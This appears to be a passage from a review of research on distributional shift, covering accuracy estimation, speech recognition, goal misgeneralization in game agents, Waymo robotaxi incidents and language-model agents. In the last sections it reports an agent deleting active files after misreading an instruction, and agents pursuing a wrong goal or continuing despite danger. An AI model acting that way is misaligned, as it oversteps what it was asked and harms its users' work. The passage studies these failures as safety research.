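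How well an estimator works depends heavily on the kind of shift. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) compared several estimators in *ALSA*, including their own, which uses a classifier's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. ALSA learns which regions of the space of raw scores tend to contain right and wrong answers. Confidence optimal transport, a third method, measures how far the predictions have moved from the expected mix of classes. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

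| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Confidence optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs of the same classes) | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes) | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-100C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| MNIST-M (altered digits) | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 (office objects from a different image source) | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
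| ogbn-arxiv (research papers from different years) | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

Thresholded confidence was excellent on newly collected photographs, where the shift was small, but useless on Office-31. ALSA avoided the largest errors but did worse than an older method on two of the six. A designer could do well by choosing the best method for each row, but would need to know what kind of shift had occurred.

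Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested twelve measures on a related task, ranking many models by their accuracy on one unlabelled dataset. On variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ranking from thresholded confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking. On three harder datasets, which include tissue slides and wildlife photographs, the average fell to 0.55, and for the tissue slides alone the correlation was 0.11. The nuclear norm, which is high when a model's predictions are both confident and spread over many classes, had an average correlation of 0.86 on the same three datasets. It may mislead when the correct predictions fall in only a few classes. For example, if nearly all the animals in front of a camera are deer, a good model will mostly predict deer. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues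 found that measures of this type became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common.

A model's own outputs aren't enough to detect all its confident errors, so some newer methods also use outside evidence. Li and colleagues compare an image classifier with CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. They blend the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and use the blend in place of the missing labels. Over 18 test sets, the estimate was off by 6.53 points on average, against 6.72 for the next best method and 8.45 for thresholded confidence. It was the best method on six of the 18 sets. On digits, it was off by 12.42 points, while simpler methods were within two points. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, so the information in CLIP's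 predictions seems to explain a modest part of the result.

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's accuracy from measurements of how far its outputs had moved. To train it, they generated millions of database questions and images, drew 30,000 shifted test sets from them, and recorded how a pool of reference models performed on each. For models outside the pool, the network's predictions were off by an average of 3.7 points for database queries and 3.8 for images. For language models that expose only their text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average error was 4.7 points. Thresholded confidence was off by about 18 points in all these tests and systematically overestimated accuracy.

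An error of four points would be good enough for many purposes, including raising the alarm at the clinic. But Pham and colleagues' method needs labelled examples of many other shifts, so its accuracy on a new shift presumably depends on whether the generated examples include a similar one.

### Training on many distributions

The 2016 paper also suggested training on many distributions, and the largest test of this has been in speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), with Amodei as first author, describes a recogniser that the Chinese company Baidu trained on 11,940 hours of English. The researchers added background noise to a random 40% of the recordings. The system was fragile with less noise and hard to train with more.

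They then varied the amount of data. With 120 hours, the system got 29% of words wrong on ordinary speech and 51% on noisy speech. With 12,000 hours, the figures were 8.5% and 13.6%. Each tenfold increase in data of the same mixture cut both error rates by about 40%, but at every size noisy speech still produced between 61% and 75% more errors than ordinary speech. The researchers guessed that the number of different speakers, microphones and surroundings mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to check.

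Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. They compared it with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of clear recordings of people reading aloud. Both models got 2.7% of words wrong on new LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other datasets, none of which Whisper had trained on, the LibriSpeech model got an average of 29.3% of words wrong and Whisper 12.8%. The relative reduction in errors averaged 55.2% across these datasets. On recordings of African American speakers from several regions, the LibriSpeech model got 35.6% of words wrong and Whisper 16.2%.

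The comparison also shows that a test on familiar data can be misleading. *Deep Speech 2* had suggested that a generic recogniser had little room left to improve on clean read speech. Over the next seven years, researchers cut the best error rate on LibriSpeech by another 73%, to 1.4%, yet models trained on it still made far more mistakes than people did on other recordings. Radford and colleagues point out that people usually take such tests without having practised on the dataset. Their scores therefore measure how well they handle unfamiliar recordings, whereas models are tested on recordings like those in their training data.

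Whisper's broad training leaves it less accurate than many specialized models on recordings like those they were trained on. When Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech recordings, many models trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper while the noise was faint. Whisper beat them all once pub noise was more than a tenth as powerful as the speech.

It is less clear whether Whisper copes with conditions absent from its training. It was trained on so much internet audio that few of the test recordings can have been entirely unlike its training data. Its results across languages suggest that its performance depends heavily on coverage, since the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in the training data for a language. For English, adding more data had almost stopped helping. Going from 54,000 hours to the full 680,000 lowered the average error of a medium-sized version only from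 10.9% to 9.9%, perhaps because it was approaching human accuracy. Training on varied data makes unfamiliar conditions rarer, but it does not guarantee good performance in those that remain.

Other researchers have tried to use varied data for more than coverage. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a method for learning features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. A model that recognises cows partly by the grass around them would do well in pastures and badly on beaches, so training on both should teach it to ignore the grass. In 2020, two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published DomainBed, a set of tests for comparing such methods on equal terms. They found that ordinary training on the pooled data, if carefully tuned, did about as well as the specialised methods. Whisper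 is consistent with that finding, since Radford and colleagues deliberately used a standard network and focused on the data.

### A recogniser that "knows when it is uncertain"

The experiment proposed in 2016 was meant to find out whether a model's confidence falls when it makes mistakes, which Whisper's accuracy figures don't measure. Huo, Zhang and Tang ran a version of it on a medium-sized English Whisper model in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025). They took 400 recorded sentences and added wordless noise with the pitch range and rhythm of speech, at 29 levels ranging from a tenth of the speech's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of +10 decibels) to 63 times its power (−18 decibels). They then compared the model's confidence in each token, a word or piece of a word, with whether the token was correct.

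Whisper did better than the 2016 paper's description of speech systems would suggest. Its accuracy began to drop quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but its calibration held up until the noise was between three and ten times as powerful as the speech. Until then, its confidence fell as it made more mistakes, as Amodei and colleagues had asked. In heavier noise its calibration broke down, and between 10% and 20% of tokens were wrong with a confidence above 0.7. In the worst conditions, 22% were.

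Huo and colleagues then added a correction that changes only the confidence, not the transcript. One small network flags tokens that are likely to be overconfident errors, and another sets how far to lower their confidence. In heavy noise, from −18 to −5 decibels, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.086 to 0.036. The share of tokens that were wrong but confident fell from 11.1% to 6.6%.

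The correction has limits that matter for the original problem:

- Huo and colleagues trained it on labelled speech with the same kind of noise as in the test. A designer who has such recordings already knows which shift to expect.
- In moderate noise it did harm. Between −5 and 0 decibels, where Whisper had been well calibrated, the calibration error doubled from 0.038 to 0.076.
- It hardly improved the model's ability to tell right words from wrong ones. With a threshold that treats both kinds of mistake equally, a reviewer would still accept about 28% of the wrong words and reject about 28% of the right ones.

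The test also covers only one recogniser and one type of artificial noise, and it leaves out accents, which were the other half of the 2016 proposal. Before measuring confidence, Huo and colleagues removed transcripts that Whisper appeared to have invented. That made the calibration figures easier to interpret but excluded what may be the most harmful errors, since an invented sentence can read as fluently as a real one.

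Radford and colleagues had seen a mild form of invention while developing Whisper, when early versions inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many transcripts on the internet label each speaker, so the model had learned to supply names even though it could rarely work them out from thirty seconds of audio. A short round of extra training on transcripts without such labels fixed this, but only because the researchers had noticed the pattern and could find data without it.

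## Systems that act: simulated agents, robotaxis and language-model agents

A speech recogniser can flag a doubtful word and leave it at that. A robot or a car has to do something while it is in doubt, even if that only means standing still. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses several things a system could do once it has detected a shift:

- Ask a human.
- Gather information, as when a robot that can't make out speech in a noisy room moves closer to the speaker.
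- Experiment where mistakes cost little, for example by trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled environment, or practise on the unfamiliar material.
- Fall back on a conservative policy.

Amodei and colleagues saw two difficulties with asking. A system that produces something complicated, such as a long transcript, may be unable to identify which question to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. In their section on safe exploration, they add that a system needs something safe to do while it waits. They knew of no work that combined conservative policies with methods for detecting a model's failures in new conditions.

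In 2025, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can avoid catastrophic errors in an unfamiliar environment. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. Most earlier guarantees relied on trial and error, which assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Sarah Liaw and Plaut later replaced the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, but this required stronger assumptions. These results are useful only where a mentor answers in time or the fallback is safe.

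### Simulated agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first tests of distributional shift for agents. The agent moves one cell at a time across a small grid and has to get past a lake of lava to reach a goal. It loses one point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained agents on one layout for a million steps, then moved the bridge over the lava up or down by one cell.

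Two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, averaged −78.5 and −72.5 on the new layouts. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would have scored about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Their input included the contents of every cell, and therefore the lava's new position. Presumably they had never learned to use this information, because the same moves had always worked in training.

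Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could either sense the lava and steer around it, or take the path farthest from the lava in the training layout to leave a margin for changes it cannot sense in time. Training on many layouts might also have worked, but then a shifted bridge would hardly have been new to the agent.

In a more recent comparison, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) show that calling an agent "robust to distributional shift" is too vague, because a method that copes with one kind of shift may fail under another. They list five things that can change: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its policy turns into actions, how the world responds and how the reward is calculated. They also reanalysed an earlier benchmark in which agents perform tasks with a simulated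 robotic hand. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the training figures estimated from published graphs.

| Method | Training conditions | Large change in colours | Large change in camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 22 |

A designer who chose by training performance would pick VRL3, which never succeeded once the colours changed.

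In their own experiment, Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, A2C and PPO on a 30-by-30 grid for 250 episodes, changed one of the five components, and continued training for another 150. No algorithm was best under every change. When the obstacles began to move, DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, whereas PPO recovered little. When the agent's view of its surroundings shifted by one cell, PPO declined only slightly, but the other two dropped sharply.

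These tests measure how well agents perform in new conditions but not whether an agent can tell that it is failing, so they cover only half of the 2016 standard.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

The lava agents lost their skill when the layout changed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a different failure, in which an agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

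By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. To make the second condition precise, they compare p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ averaged over agents with various goals, with p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over policies that do not optimise anything. If p_agt(τ) is higher on average, the agent is acting towards a goal. A lava agent that keeps bumping into a wall would probably not meet this second condition.

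The failure can occur only when training is varied enough to teach real skill and a substitute goal coincides with the intended one in training but not afterwards. The researchers expect agents to learn the substitute when it is easier, as "go right" seems to be. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, just as nothing in the training of Plaut's coffee robot shows what to do about a vase.

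The agents in Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", such as the one that overloads a power grid, do harm because they misread their situation. The section does not describe failures like that of the CoinRun agent, which could locate the coin exactly and still run past it. Leike and colleagues argued that faults in the reward deserved higher priority than problems such as distributional shift, because an agent gains reward by becoming more robust. The CoinRun failure weakens this argument, since the wrong goal earned full reward throughout training and the agent had no incentive to correct it.

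More varied training helps if it varies the right feature. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, cited here as *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. The original levels already varied in almost every other respect, but a designer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before deciding to vary it.

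Success rates can also hide the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

Detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult too. Tu Trinh, Mohamad Danesh and colleagues tried to make such agents ask for help in unfamiliar levels. Sophisticated methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it. This is probably because the coin, the walls and the monsters all look as they did in training, and only their arrangement is new. The simple rule works in a game, where a wasted minute does no harm, but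 a car heading into deep water would need help sooner.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was running a driverless taxi service there. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send a request for confirmation that their choice is the safest. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over until they could return to their depots in waves.

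Suppose a robotaxi company's staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Having four times the capacity they normally need would be ample if cars ran into trouble at different times, but a power cut causes the same trouble for all of them at once.

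The cars also lacked a good way to wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith notes that they appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes, and that some blocked others. Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street, but a row of stopped cars can hold up an ambulance. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane until help arrives, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that can bring itself to safety.

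Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service and was adapting them to its current scale. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but safety at dark junctions will depend more on the software making the right decision.

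### Robotaxis in flood water

In the power cut, the cars requested help but received it too late. Four months later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the incident. According to the form, the defect was a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" in such cases, and a car could lose control in the water.

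Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected driverless system. It had applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the form in May.

In safety engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to operate in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that nobody can assume a system's safety guarantees hold outside this domain. Conditions inside the domain can also be a problem if the training data hardly covered them. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be almost absent from the training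 images. Waymo's interim remedy made the domain smaller. This resembles the contracts discussed earlier, because the company can check a weather forecast without relying on a car's judgement of the water in front of it.

Flooding remained a problem after the remedy. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had by then failed to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo paused the service before the next storm arrived, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) adds that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing service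 is the most conservative policy available. It works even if no car can recognise a flooded street, but people lose the service on days when many streets may be passable.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with other unusual road conditions that month. California temporarily barred Waymo from its freeways after three cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then announced two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links them to incidents with closed freeway lanes and with people directing traffic by hand.

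The evidence that all these incidents are cases of distributional shift is thin. Waymo does not attribute the delays in the power cut or the flood incident to training data, and it left the recall form's field for the cause blank. In the flood incident, the car may have learned from too few flooded roads or misjudged the depth, or engineers may have written a rule that made it slow down. In the power cut, the cars had instructions for dark traffic signals but had not faced so many at one time, and the weak point seems to have been the support system around the cars.

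Waymo also has an interest in how these events look. Its account of the power cut gives the number of signals the cars crossed but not how many requests they sent, how long they waited or how many blocked a road, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often or whether human drivers would have done better. Smith calls on the company to explain what happened in each case and why, to say what it does not yet know, and to report when and how it has made its changes.

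### The people around the system

The backlog in San Francisco fits a wider criticism of the 2016 paper. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argue that the earlier paper's vocabulary leaves out the organisations and people on whom safety depends. Two of their cases involve cars that failed to recognise what was in front of them, although distributional shift is not among the problems they examine.

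In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The board named the driver's overreliance on automation and Tesla's ineffective way of checking that drivers were paying attention as key causes.

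Raji and Dobbe also examine IBM's Watson, which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million trying to turn into an adviser for doctors. Watson learned from guidelines and published studies instead of patient records. It did not change its recommendations when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, based on evidence that included only four lung cancer patients. They conclude that researchers should study how companies build, test and maintain their systems, and should give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

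The criticism is fair to Section 7, where Amodei and colleagues suggest asking a human but say little about whether the human will be attentive, trained or free to answer. They did limit their subject to accidents caused by poor design, and listed policy and fairness as separate topics. The technical failures in these cases also matter more than the official causes suggest. The Tesla's collision warning never sounded, so the driver got no signal that the car had not detected the truck. A system that "knows when it is performing badly" would have given one. Better detection could make an inattentive driver less dangerous, but it could not have answered the requests that piled up in San Francisco, which required staff and emergency planning, as Smith and others had urged.

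### Language-model agents

Many of the newest systems that act are language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web browsers and code editors. Errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), lists this accumulation of errors among the features that make agents riskier than models that answer a single question. Agents also work for long stretches without a human check and meet situations their designers did not anticipate.

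In practice the errors are not independent, because an agent's actions change the situations it meets next. One of the survey's examples is an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes active files because they match the word "old". It must then work in a project with missing parts, which may be unlike anything in its training. The 2016 paper treats p\* as a fixed distribution, but for an agent p\* depends partly on its own policy. Wibowo and colleagues point out that a new policy can lead an agent into situations its data hardly covered, even when the world has not changed. Retraining an agent for one deployment distribution can therefore change the distribution it faces.

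Knowing when to stop or ask is therefore important, and some evidence suggests that simple measures help. Plaut and colleagues found that language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that the further training that turns them into chat assistants damages this calibration. The assistants' probabilities still help to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a designer could use them to decide when an agent should ask. In a separate study, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and others found that agents tended to continue even when there was danger. When they added an instruction that the agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out harmful consequences, average safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.
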